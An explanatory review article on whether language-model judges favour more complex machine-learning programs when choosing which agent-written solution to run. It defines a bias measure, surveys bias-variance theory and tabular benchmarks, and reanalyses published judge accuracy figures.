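# Complexity bias when language models judge machine-learning solutions

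## What is complexity bias in a judge of machine-learning solutions?

A machine-learning agent is software that uses a large language model to do the work of a data scientist. It receives a dataset and a goal, such as predicting taxi fares or spotting cancer in tissue scans. It writes a program that trains a predictive model, runs the program, and uses the score to try to improve it. Writing a program is quick, but running it can take hours because the model has to be trained. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can therefore propose far more programs than they can run. Several recent systems have a language model read the programs first and predict which one will score best, so that only that one has to be run.

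Complexity bias is a judge's tendency to pick the more complex candidate solution more often than the more complex one wins. The judge is a language model, and the candidate solutions are the complete programs it compares. It bases its choice on the code, a description of the task and perhaps some facts about the data, without measurements of how the candidates perform. A candidate with a large neural network and elaborate data preparation may well win, but it may also lose to a plainer method that suits a small dataset better.

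### Writing, running and scoring

The agent in *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) shows the basic loop. It keeps all its programs in a tree and begins by drafting a few from scratch. If a program crashes, AIDE reads the error log and attempts a repair. Otherwise it takes the best working program so far and makes one "atomic" change, such as a different training algorithm, so that any change in the score has a single cause. At the end it returns the program with the best score. Every program in the tree requires one execution, meaning a real run including training. Most later agents build on AIDE, according to *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

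The validation score guides this search. A program computes it by training on part of the training data and measuring its performance on the rest. The final result depends on the test score, which comes from data whose answers the agent never sees. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, the central study of judges in this setting, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. So even hours of execution give a noisy signal, and a judge should not be expected to be perfect.

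Researchers usually test these agents on *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model. The benchmark ranks an agent's submission against the original human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's thresholds. In a competition with a thousand teams or more, for example, a bronze medal requires a place in the top tenth. Each attempt in the original experiments had 24 hours and one graphics processor. A single AIDE program could run for nine hours before the system stopped it, so an attempt had time for two runs of that length and part of a third.

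The best agent in 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0%, from one run with a 48-hour time limit. The longer time limit makes the comparison uneven, but it also shows that time to run programs is still useful.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that much of that time is wasted, since most runs end in programs that the agent discards. Under their strict definition of choosing beforehand, the selector receives the task and the candidates and returns one candidate without executing any. Even training a candidate on a small sample of the data counts as execution, because it gathers new evidence.

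In practice, a judge usually compares two programs at a time. Zheng and colleagues' agent, ForeAgent, writes ten candidates at a time, compares them in pairs and runs the winner. Foster and colleagues' system holds a knockout tournament among fifteen candidates. Researchers therefore usually measure a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the program with the better test score, where guessing gives 50%.

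### What the judge is comparing

Every candidate trains a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function's outputs come close to known answers.

Gradient-boosted trees are a common choice for data in tables. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to an example, such as whether a trip is longer than five kilometres or whether it started at an airport. Gradient boosting adds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM is a popular software library for this, and its models take little computation to run. *EarlyEval* (2026), which uses LightGBM to forecast whether an agent's run will succeed, reports that evaluating several hundred input values takes well under a millisecond on one processor core.

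A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The number of layers is the network's depth. Transformers are neural networks in which each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence, can use information from every other part through a mechanism called attention. Programmers usually start from a transformer already trained on a large body of text or images and adapt it. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, often by averaging them. Boosted trees are already an ensemble of trees, but a candidate may also average several LightGBM models or combine them with neural networks.

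More parameters let a model capture finer patterns, including ones that occur in the training data only by chance. A model that learns these chance patterns does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. The risk grows when there are fewer examples, and it can also grow with target skew, an uneven distribution of the values to predict. Zheng and colleagues illustrate skew with a dataset in which 91.5% of cases belong to one class and 8.5% to the other. A thousand such cases would include only 85 examples of the rarer class. A model could be right 91.5% of the time by always predicting the common class, without having learned to tell the two apart.

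Data fit is how well a model's design suits the size, distribution and structure of the data. In one pair of solutions from Zheng and colleagues, the more complex one had the worse data fit. The task, from a Google competition, was to predict 30 subjective qualities of questions and answers, such as helpfulness. One solution was a deep neural network with cross-attention, which relates one text to another, and the other was a LightGBM ensemble. The dataset had only about 5,500 examples and skewed targets, and the LightGBM ensemble was the better program. The judge chose the ensemble, but human evaluators preferred the deep network. Zheng and colleagues call this preference "complexity bias" and also attribute it to models that go by code complexity alone. This single example doesn't show how common the error is, and small datasets do not always favour the simpler model.

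### The judge, the agent and the finished model

The complaint that AI overcomplicates machine learning can be about a judge's choices, the programs an agent writes, or the final model. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A judge favours complexity if it picks the complex candidate too often from the candidates it receives. Testing this requires pairs of programs with known test scores. An agent's preference for complexity shows earlier, in the solutions it proposes. If all ten proposals are ensembles of transformers, even an unbiased judge will pick one. In Foster and colleagues' main experiments, the same language model wrote the candidates and chose among them. It would be unsurprising if such a model favoured complexity in both roles, but establishing this would require measuring each role separately.

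An overengineered model is more complex than an available alternative that scores as well or better on unseen data. Showing that a model is overengineered requires building the simpler alternative and running it. Overengineered models can arise without a biased judge. AIDE, for example, returns the program with the best validation score and does not penalize complexity, so a complex program that scores slightly higher on the validation data, perhaps by luck, beats a simpler one.

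A biased judge does not always lead to an overengineered model. ForeAgent still runs the program the judge chose, and a bad score counts against it. But if the judge rejects a simple candidate, ForeAgent does not run it, so nobody learns what it would have scored.

### Real and apparent complexity

Before anyone can say that a judge prefers complex programs, somebody has to decide which program in a pair is the more complex. The obvious things to count are parameters, depth and the steps in the data pipeline. Zheng and colleagues had a language model score every program from 1 to 10 on three aspects:

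- **Model architecture:** the number of parameters, the amount of computation, the depth and the novelty of the design.
- **Data pipeline:** the preprocessing, the artificial variation of training examples and any custom sampling.
- **Code engineering:** the custom logic, the dependencies, and whether the code uses messy loops or clean library calls.

The aggregate score gives a ranking, and "pick the higher score" is the complexity heuristic, a rule that serves as a baseline for judges.

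A solution can be complex in one of these aspects and simple in another. A few lines of code can load a transformer with hundreds of millions of parameters, while a long script of hand-built features may feed a small tree model. The code-engineering score also depends partly on how the program is written, so replacing a messy loop with an equivalent library call would lower it without changing any predictions. Because a language model assigned the scores, they may also reflect some of the same weaknesses as the judges they help evaluate.

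Apparent complexity is anything that makes code or text look sophisticated without changing what the code does or the text claims. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) studies "dummy functions", which researchers insert into a program to make it look more elaborate, and calls the resulting shift in a judge's evaluation "illusory complexity bias". A dummy function cannot improve a prediction, so a judge that rewards it is wrong, and this is clear without running the program. Real complexity does change the predictions, sometimes for the better, so whether a judge gives it too much credit depends on which programs actually perform better.

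### Measuring the bias

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in a judge as a systematic, non-random tendency. Its catalogue of biases includes complexity bias, which is a preference for complex or detailed explanations even when a simpler one is equally or more effective. Measuring this bias requires knowing when the simpler option was at least as good.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, faced the same problem with length. They found that the language model GPT-4 generally chose the longer of two answers, but they did not call this a bias on that evidence alone, because the longer answers might have been better.

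For programs the test scores settle the matter. Take a set of pairs in which one program is more complex than the other and one of the two has the better test score. The bias is then

**B = P(judge picks the more complex program) − P(the more complex program wins).**

Both terms include the pairs in which the more complex program wins and the judge picks it, so these pairs cancel in the subtraction. The remaining pairs in the first term are errors towards complexity, in which the judge picked the complex program and it lost. The remaining pairs in the second are errors towards simplicity, in which the judge picked the simple program and the complex one won. So B is also the share of pairs with an error towards complexity minus the share with an error towards simplicity.

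Here is an invented example with 100 pairs.

| | More complex program wins | Simpler program wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the more complex program | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Judge picks the simpler program | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Across 100 pairs, the judge picks the more complex program 65 times, and the more complex program wins 55 times, so B = 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. The judge wrongly picks the more complex program in 25 pairs and the simpler one in 15, which gives the same result, 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Its pairwise accuracy is 60%.

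A second judge might also be right 60 times but make 20 errors towards complexity and 20 towards simplicity. Its B is zero, so it has no complexity bias despite being as inaccurate as the first judge. The complexity heuristic, applied to the same pairs, makes all 45 of its errors towards complexity and has a B of 0.45.

Usually picking the more complex program is therefore not in itself a bias when the more complex program usually wins. Suppose it wins 70 pairs out of 100. A judge that picks it 70 times has a B of zero. A judge that picks it only 60 times has a B of −0.10, which is a bias towards simplicity, even though it still picks the complex program in most pairs. Real judges may have negative values. For length, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports bias scores from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, which favoured longer answers, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured shorter ones.

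B is an average over pairs, so opposite errors can cancel out. For example, a judge might pick the more complex program in 60% of pairs whatever the dataset. On small tables, where complex programs win 40% of the time, its B is +0.20. On large image collections, where they win 80% of the time, its B is −0.20. If a study pools equal numbers of pairs from each, B is zero, even though the judge ignored the data. A study of whether judges attend to data fit therefore has to report B separately for different kinds of dataset.

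Saito and colleagues measured length bias differently, by comparing error rates. They calculated how much more often the judge disagrees with people when people preferred the shorter answer than when they preferred the longer one. The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) uses a similar measure for judges that favour their own writing, based on a definition of fairness known as equal opportunity.

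Error rates can suggest the opposite bias from B. Suppose complex programs win 80 pairs and simple ones win 20, and the judge gets 12 of the 80 wrong and 8 of the 20. Its error rate is 15% when the complex program wins and 40% when the simple one does, which suggests a bias toward complexity. But the judge picks the complex program only 76 times, fewer than the 80 times it wins, so B is −0.04. This conflict disappears when each kind of program wins half the time, because B is then half the difference between the error rates. Zheng and colleagues' pairs are close to that split, since the complexity heuristic is right in 50.8% of them.

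B also gives every error the same weight, whether the two test scores were nearly equal or far apart. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one candidate always scores 0.60, while its rival scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and zero otherwise. A judge that always picks the rival makes slightly fewer errors than one that always picks the first candidate, but the rival's average score is only about 0.31. If complex programs fail outright more often than simple ones, a judge with a B of zero could still lower an agent's scores a good deal by choosing them.

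## When does a simpler model beat a more complex one?

Measuring a judge's complexity bias requires knowing when the more complex program actually performs better. Statisticians usually divide a model's error on new data into three parts. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that would remain even with unlimited training data because the model is too simple to express the real pattern. Variance is the error that arises because the fitted model depends on the particular training sample. Noise is the variation that no model could predict from the available inputs. Making a model more flexible usually lowers its bias and raises its variance, and whether this reduces the total error depends mostly on how much data there is.

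### A worked example

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input columns, called predictors. The least-squares method chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error on the training examples. Suppose there are n examples and p predictors, the predictors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the true relation really is linear, with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is then

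**excess error = σ² × p / (n − p − 1)**, provided n is greater than p + 1.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that estimating the weight of a useless predictor adds exactly as much expected error as estimating the weight of a useful one. For a given table of training inputs X, the errors in the estimated weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over random Gaussian inputs is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors. Calculating the expected squared error on a new example multiplies this average by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹, so each of the p predictors contributes σ²/(n − p − 1).

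With 200 examples, the estimation error is 10/189, or about 0.05 noise variances, for 10 predictors and 100/99, or about 1.01, for 100 predictors. Going from 10 to 100 predictors therefore adds about 0.96 noise variances of estimation error. With 5,500 examples, the same increase adds only about 0.017.

This is only the variance side. The 90 extra predictors may also carry information about the target, and leaving them out creates bias. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give a formula that covers both for independent predictors:

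**total error = (σ² + omitted signal) × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))**.

The omitted signal is the variance in the target that the left-out predictors would have explained. Setting the two models' errors equal gives the amount of signal above which the 90 extra predictors are worth including. With 200 examples, that amount is 90/99, or about 0.91, times the noise variance. With 5,500 examples, it is 90/5,399, or about 0.017, times the noise variance.

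Suppose they carry 0.2 noise variances. The total errors, in units of the noise variance, are then:

| Training examples | 10 predictors | 100 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.26 | 2.01 |
| 551 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 5,500 | 1.20 | 1.02 |

The simpler model clearly wins with 200 examples and clearly loses with 5,500. If the noise variance doubles and the signal stays the same, the crossover moves from 551 examples to 1,001. A judge can read the number of examples and often the number of predictors from the task and the code, but it usually can't tell how much signal the extra predictors carry.

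Real data are rarely Gaussian, and this mostly makes prediction harder. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that no method can guarantee an excess error below σ²p/(n − p + 1) for every possible set of true weights, whatever the distribution of the predictors. For 100 predictors and 200 examples, that limit is 0.99 noise variances, so the Gaussian figure of 1.01 is close to the best case. Prediction is harder when a few training examples influence the fit much more than the rest. But the limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the true weights, and most modern models make some assumption about them.

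### More parameters than examples

A model with as many parameters as examples should perform very badly according to the formula above. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected error is infinite when the number of parameters, p, is within one of the number of examples, n, but falls again as p increases further. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the method they study picks the set with the smallest weights.

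One of their examples has 40 training observations, 100 possible predictors, and a total signal 25 times the noise variance. If the predictors enter the model in random order, the best choice is to use all 100. By their formula, this gives an error of about 0.67, compared with 1.04 for always predicting zero, and every model with between 1 and 38 predictors does worse than predicting zero. If the most useful predictors enter first, however, the best model has fewer than 40. So a small model can do better here only if somebody knows which predictors to keep.

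Researchers call this fall, peak and second fall in error "double descent". *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the pattern has little practical relevance, because it depends on measuring complexity by parameter count and is not expected under ordinary practices such as early stopping, which halts training before the model fits every detail of the training data.

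For a judge, it matters more that large models can generalize well at all. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this with polynomials. A 15th-order polynomial can bend enough to fit chance patterns, but a penalty that grows with each higher power makes it use the high powers only when fitting the data requires them. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalized model learns a straight line, even though it has 16 coefficients. Wilson compared this model with a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one on three problems and a range of sample sizes. The penalized model was as good as or better than both at every size.

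Parameter count is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting unless the judge also considers regularization. A large network with early stopping and a penalty on large weights may be less likely to overfit than a smaller network with neither.

### Trees and neural networks on tables

Most of the evidence on which model suits which dataset comes from tabular data, where researchers argued for years about boosted trees and neural networks. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) ran what was then the largest comparison, testing 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets with between 32 and about a million examples. They tried up to 30 settings for each algorithm on each of ten splits of the data, training 538,650 models in total.

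No algorithm dominated, and nearly all of them came first on at least one dataset and last on another. The table gives average ranks for some of them, where 1 is best and 19 is worst. CatBoost and XGBoost are boosted-tree libraries like LightGBM, and TabPFN is a pretrained transformer for tabular data.

| Algorithm | Type | 98 datasets | 57 datasets with at most 1,250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
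| CatBoost | boosted trees | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| TabPFN | pretrained transformer | 5.89 | 4.88 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 6.87 | 8.30 |
| ResNet | neural network | 7.65 | 6.75 |
| FT-Transformer | transformer without pretraining | 8.14 | 7.93 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 8.46 | 10.00 |
| Linear model | linear | 12.18 | 10.21 |

The linear model gains two places on small datasets, as the worked example would suggest, but still ranks in the lower half. LightGBM falls well behind ResNet. McElfresh and colleagues found that boosted trees generally did comparatively better on larger datasets, and suggest that this is because each split then rests on more examples. These results do not support a general rule of choosing LightGBM over a neural network because the dataset is small, though the argument is plausible.

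The choice between trees and networks also mattered less than the debate implied. For about a third of the datasets, trying 30 CatBoost settings improved results more than choosing between the best tree method and the best network at default settings. This matters for judges because they compare two particular programs, and one may be a badly tuned member of the better family.

### Skewed features and skewed targets

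McElfresh and colleagues found a clearer advantage for trees on irregular datasets, where some features are skewed or heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed feature has rare but extreme values, such as a column of incomes where most are below 100,000 and a few are in the tens of millions.

A tree tests only whether a value is above or below a threshold. It can split off the very rich and go on dividing everyone else, and it could make the same splits if every income were replaced by its logarithm. A neural network multiplies the income by a weight, so the size of the number matters. Programmers usually rescale the incomes first, but a few enormous values squeeze the ordinary ones into a narrow range, which makes them hard for the network to distinguish.

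Preprocessing can remove much of this disadvantage. The version of TabPFN in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also receives each value's rank within its column. A skewed column and its logarithm have the same ranks, and extreme values don't squeeze the other ranks into a narrow range. A judge should check whether the network's program does something similar before counting skewed features against the network.

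Trees have no such protection from skew in the target. A regression tree averages the training targets in each branch to make its prediction, so a few extreme targets can shift the prediction a long way, and taking the logarithm of the target changes what the tree learns. In classification, having few examples of the rare class limits both families.

McElfresh and colleagues found that boosted trees performed better when the classes were more unbalanced, particularly compared with SAINT, another transformer for tables. This is weak evidence for preferring trees whenever the target is skewed. Target skew is probably more useful for checking details of a program, such as whether its validation data contain enough of the rare class, than for choosing between a tree and a network.

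### What pretraining changes

A more recent benchmark favors neural networks over trees, but only when each model is ensembled. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053, with 500 to 250,000 training examples each. When the researchers kept only the best of up to 201 settings for each model, CatBoost, a tree-based model, came first. When they combined several settings of the same model into an ensemble, neural networks were the strongest on average, and the top three models were the neural networks TabM and RealMLP and the tree-based LightGBM.

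A simulated ensemble of all the models did better still, and Erickson and colleagues call the contest between trees and deep learning a "false dichotomy". Their results are also good evidence that added complexity can help, since averaging more models raised accuracy, though it also slowed predictions.

On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training examples and 500 features, the second version of TabPFN led by a wide margin. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on a large number of synthetic tables. It takes a real task's training examples and the cases to predict as input, and outputs the predictions without changing its parameters.

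Pretraining weakens the rule "small dataset, simple model". TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, which is 220,000 per row on a table with 1,000 rows. Those rows would be far too few to fit the parameters, but pretraining has already set them, so the model only uses the rows to identify which of the patterns it has learned to expect is present. The p in the worked example should therefore count only what has to be learned from the task's own examples.

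The same applies to text. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) used a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters to turn each text into 32 numbers, which were then given to the models being tested. A least-squares fit to those numbers would have p = 32, and by the formula it would add about 0.19 noise variances of error with 200 examples. Programs that also fine-tune the pretrained model, adjusting its own parameters, are more likely to overfit, but they start from values that are already useful.

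Pretrained models don't always win, however. Purucker and colleagues also tried TF-IDF, an old method that represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. The pretrained model beat TF-IDF in 78% of comparisons on short texts, but in only 6% when the texts averaged more than 50 characters. Reducing a long text to 32 numbers may have lost too much information. The Google question-and-answer task, where LightGBM beat a deep network, also has texts longer than 50 characters.

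In a comparison on 142 datasets, at least one of three pretrained models for tabular data clearly beat the conventional models on 50% of the datasets and matched them on another 20%. The conventional models, which were tree-based models, ordinary neural networks and a linear model, clearly won on the remaining 42. These datasets tended to be large, to have many columns, or to require predictions about later periods or groups not in the training data.

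Newer pretrained models have narrowed these gaps. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on both benchmarks. On TabArena it is 130 rating points ahead of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models. That lead corresponds to beating AutoGluon about 68% of the time. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on datasets with more than 100,000 rows. Prior Labs sells the model and employs some of the researchers behind each benchmark.

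*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports a similar division on medical data. The previous version, TabPFN-3, scored 0.842 against XGBoost's 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart dataset, but both leads are smaller than the reported variation in the scores. XGBoost had larger leads on two large hospital databases, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU, and both are well outside that variation.

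On small tables, the candidate with by far the most parameters is now often the best. Before rejecting a transformer because there are only 800 rows, a judge needs to check whether the program trains it from scratch.

### Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* and earlier work, Domingos agrees that if two models predict new data equally well, it makes sense to choose the simpler one, because simplicity is valuable in itself. But he rejects, as a general law, the claim that if two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will predict new data better.

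More complex models beat simpler ones in plenty of cases, including ensembles. Webb's *Occam's razor in machine learning* describes a program that reduces the prediction error of finished decision trees by systematically adding complexity to them.

Preferring simpler models also faces a theoretical objection. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) discusses a theorem that every learning method is right on 50% of the examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels to a set of examples. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if the problems people want to solve tend to have simple answers.

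Goldblum and colleagues found that a trained network can compress the labels of real datasets, both tables and images, well below their original size, which is almost never possible for random labels. They conclude that one flexible model with a preference for simple solutions can work for both small and large datasets.

This is a good reason to expect simple patterns in real data, but it doesn't favour short programs or small models. The simplicity is in the function a model learns, as when Wilson's 15th-order polynomial learns a straight line. Elaborate code can produce a simple function, so a judge that always chose the simpler program would make the same kind of mistake as one that always chose the more complex program.

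### Which dataset facts are informative?

Sample size is the most obvious fact to give a judge, and in the worked example it reverses the result, but its effect is much weaker across real datasets. McElfresh and colleagues correlated various dataset statistics with each algorithm's error relative to the others. For LightGBM, the statistic with the strongest correlation was the logarithm of the number of examples, at between −0.28 and −0.36, so its relative error tended to fall as datasets grew. For XGBoost, the correlation with the same statistic was between −0.18 and −0.27.

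A correlation of −0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation. If both quantities followed a bell curve, guessing that LightGBM does better than usual on datasets of above-median size and worse on the others would be right about 60% of the time. That is not far enough above chance to settle a choice between two programs. For CatBoost, the statistic most strongly correlated with relative error was how much of the information in the features is irrelevant to the target. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.34, so CatBoost lost some of its advantage on noisy data.

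Some dataset characteristics also tend to occur together. Of the datasets where the task was to predict later periods from earlier ones, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, so the pretrained models' apparent weakness on these tasks may have been due to dataset size. Purucker and colleagues therefore analyzed size, number of columns, type of feature and type of task together. Only two characteristics remained statistically significant predictors of the best pretrained model's rank: having more than 100,000 rows, and requiring predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital.

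How the organizers chose the test data may be more informative than any statistic of the table. Purucker and colleagues ranked models on two datasets that called for predictions about new groups, once under the proper test and once under a random split. The rank correlations between the two were only 0.49 and 0.60, so roughly a quarter of the pairs of models changed order in one dataset and a fifth in the other. A judge that assumed the wrong kind of test could choose wrongly in those pairs even if it knew the sample size and the skew of every column.

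## Do language models pick the more complex solution?

The main evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who asked two language models to compare thousands of pairs of programs with known test scores. Both judges did clearly better than guessing, while a rule that always picks the more complex program did not. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the judges do not rely on complexity. The results rule out a judge that goes by complexity alone, but a judge with a strong preference for either complex or simple programs could have reached the same accuracy.

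### The programs and the pairs

The programs came from two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, which adds a library of expert knowledge to AIDE's tree search. Using the language models DeepSeek-V3.1 and o3-mini, the agents produced 1,329 working programs for 26 tasks from MLE-bench. Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates, labelled the programs by method and limited how many could use the most common methods. This left 895 programs, with at most 50 per task.

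The programs for a single task can differ greatly. For example, the 50 programs for identifying whether Poe, Shelley or Lovecraft wrote a passage range from naive Bayes and logistic regression, which are among the simplest classifiers, to several kinds of transformer.

Zheng and colleagues then paired each program with every other program for the same task. They discarded pairs they considered ambiguous. They also balanced how often the winner appeared first or second, so that a judge could not gain by favouring one position. This produced 18,438 pairs.

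The filter removed only 348 of the 18,786 pairs that the 895 programs can form within tasks, and 196 of the removed pairs came from a single task about pet photos. Many of the remaining pairs probably have nearly equal scores. In one agent run that Zheng and colleagues show, all the programs scored between 0.377 and 0.385. No judge could reliably predict such small differences from the code, so pairs like these lower the accuracies.

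The number of pairs also varies widely between tasks. Eleven tasks have 50 programs each and supply 73% of the pairs, while four tasks have 15 pairs or fewer. The overall accuracy weights every pair equally, so it mostly reflects those eleven tasks.

Each judge received the task description, a data report and the code of both programs, and had to give its reasoning before naming a winner. The prompt also included an instruction not to choose a program merely for being deeper or more complex, so the results may understate any preference for complexity that the judges would show without it. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues applied the complexity heuristic to the same pairs.

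### How accurate were the judges?

The heuristic was right in 50.8% of pairs. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The table gives their accuracy overall and for some groups of pairs.

| Pairs | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| Text tasks | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Image tasks | 59.3% | 55.4% |
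| Other data science tasks | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Programs with different algorithms | 62.8% | 59.0% |
| Programs with the same algorithm | 60.7% | 58.7% |

These figures are averages over three runs, and the overall accuracies varied by only 0.2 or 0.3 points between runs. The limited number of programs is a larger source of uncertainty, which that variation doesn't capture. A program can appear in up to 49 pairs, so one surprising test score affects many comparisons.

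Suppose a rule ranks the n programs for a task in an order unrelated to their test scores. On average it gets half the pairs right, and the number it gets right has a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72. Summing the variances over the 26 tasks gives a standard deviation of about 225 pairs, or 1.2 percentage points. DeepSeek's accuracy is about nine standard deviations above 50% and GPT-5.1's is about seven, so luck cannot explain either result. The heuristic's accuracy is less than one standard deviation above 50%, so there is no clear sign in this collection that the more complex program is more likely to win.

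Zheng and colleagues found that the judges were no more accurate on pairs from the same agent run than on other pairs. DeepSeek was right on 60.4% of same-run pairs and 61.7% of the others, and GPT-5.1 on 58.7% and 58.9%. If the judges had succeeded mainly by recognizing an agent's early, unfinished attempts, they should have done better on same-run pairs.

Zheng and colleagues grouped the results by how complex the programs were. DeepSeek was right in 61.3% of cases at medium complexity and 59.6% at high complexity, a drop they call a "complexity tax". The drop is small, only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs at high complexity, and it did not appear on every type of task. On text tasks, DeepSeek did best with highly complex programs, at 80.1%, compared with 69.8% for simple ones. On the other data science tasks, it fell from 57.2% for simple programs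 to 50.0% for highly complex ones. These figures measure how hard the programs are to judge, not which program the judge tends to pick.

Accuracy also rose with the gap between the two programs' complexity scores. The judges beat the heuristic even when the gap was small, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that the judges use more than complexity. That is reasonable, because complexity is little help in choosing between programs with similar scores. But a preference for complexity should matter most when the gap is large. If the more complex program wins most of those pairs, a judge that always picks it will look accurate there too.

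#### Larger models and longer lists

Zheng and colleagues tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rose with size but hardly improved beyond 30 billion. Some of the models were general and others were specialized for code, so size was not the only difference between them. Reasoning seemed to matter more than size. On a subset of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek was right 61.3% of the time when it reasoned first and 55.9% when it answered directly. Small models can also do better with training. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a nine-billion-parameter model trained on execution results reached 79.4% accuracy on 12,438 pairs.

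Judges also had trouble with longer lists. When DeepSeek ranked several programs at once, it put the best one first only 31.1% of the time. Part of the drop from its accuracy on pairs is unavoidable, because a random guess is less likely to pick the best of several programs than the better of two. The Spearman rank correlation was about 0.23, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is a random one.

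The pairwise result is not much stronger when converted to a rank correlation. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 61.3% accuracy corresponds to 0.613 − 0.387, or about 0.23. Spearman's correlation is usually somewhat higher than Kendall's for the same rankings. DeepSeek was therefore somewhat worse at ranking lists than at comparing pairs, but it was weak at both.

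#### A smaller retest

In *DSWorld*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) found lower accuracies when they tested several models on 471 randomly chosen pairs from the same collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 53.9% of the pairs, o4-mini on 51.4% and GPT-4o on 49.2%.

They drew up to 20 pairs from each task, so most tasks counted equally. The equal weighting explains only a little of the difference, since applying it to Zheng and colleagues' task results lowers DeepSeek's accuracy from 61.5% to 59.4%. With only 471 pairs, chance could easily account for another two or three points. The way the model answered may account for much of the rest, since DeepSeek scored only 55.9% in the original study when it did not reason first.

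Yang and colleagues also trained a model to predict what happens when data science code runs. It was right 95.0% of the time about whether the code would run successfully, but only 51.8% of the time about which of two programs would score better.

### What do the accuracies reveal about bias?

The gap between the judges and the complexity heuristic shows that the judges use some information besides complexity. Zheng and colleagues treat it as proof that the judges reason about the programs instead of following a rule of thumb, but a judge can use good information and still give complexity too much weight. Detecting that requires knowing whether the judges' errors tended to favor the more complex solution, and the paper reports only the number of errors.

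The published figures limit how large the bias can be. DeepSeek was wrong in 38.5% of pairs. The heuristic was right in 50.8% of pairs, so, ignoring ties in the complexity scores, the more complex program won in 50.8% of pairs.

If all of DeepSeek's errors favored the more complex program, it picked that program in 89.3% of pairs, made up of the 50.8% where that program won and another 38.5% where it lost. If all its errors favored the simpler program, it picked the more complex one in only 12.3% of pairs (50.8% minus 38.5%). B, the rate at which the judge picks the more complex program minus the rate at which that program wins, could therefore be anywhere from −0.385 to +0.385.

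All three judges in this table have an accuracy of 61.5%:

| | All errors towards simplicity | Errors evenly divided | All errors towards complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more complex program | 12.3% | 50.8% | 89.3% |
| Correct when the more complex program wins | 24.2% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Correct when the simpler program wins | 100% | 60.9% | 21.7% |
| B | −0.385 | 0 | +0.385 |

GPT-5.1 made more errors, so its range is slightly wider, from −0.412 to +0.412.

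Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a judge automatically picks the more complex program in a random 30% of pairs. In the other 70%, it weighs the evidence, is right 66.1% of the time and makes equal numbers of errors in each direction. Its overall accuracy would be 0.3 × 50.8% + 0.7 × 66.1%, or 61.5%, the same as DeepSeek's. Yet it would pick the more complex program in 65.6% of pairs, and its B would be about +0.15.

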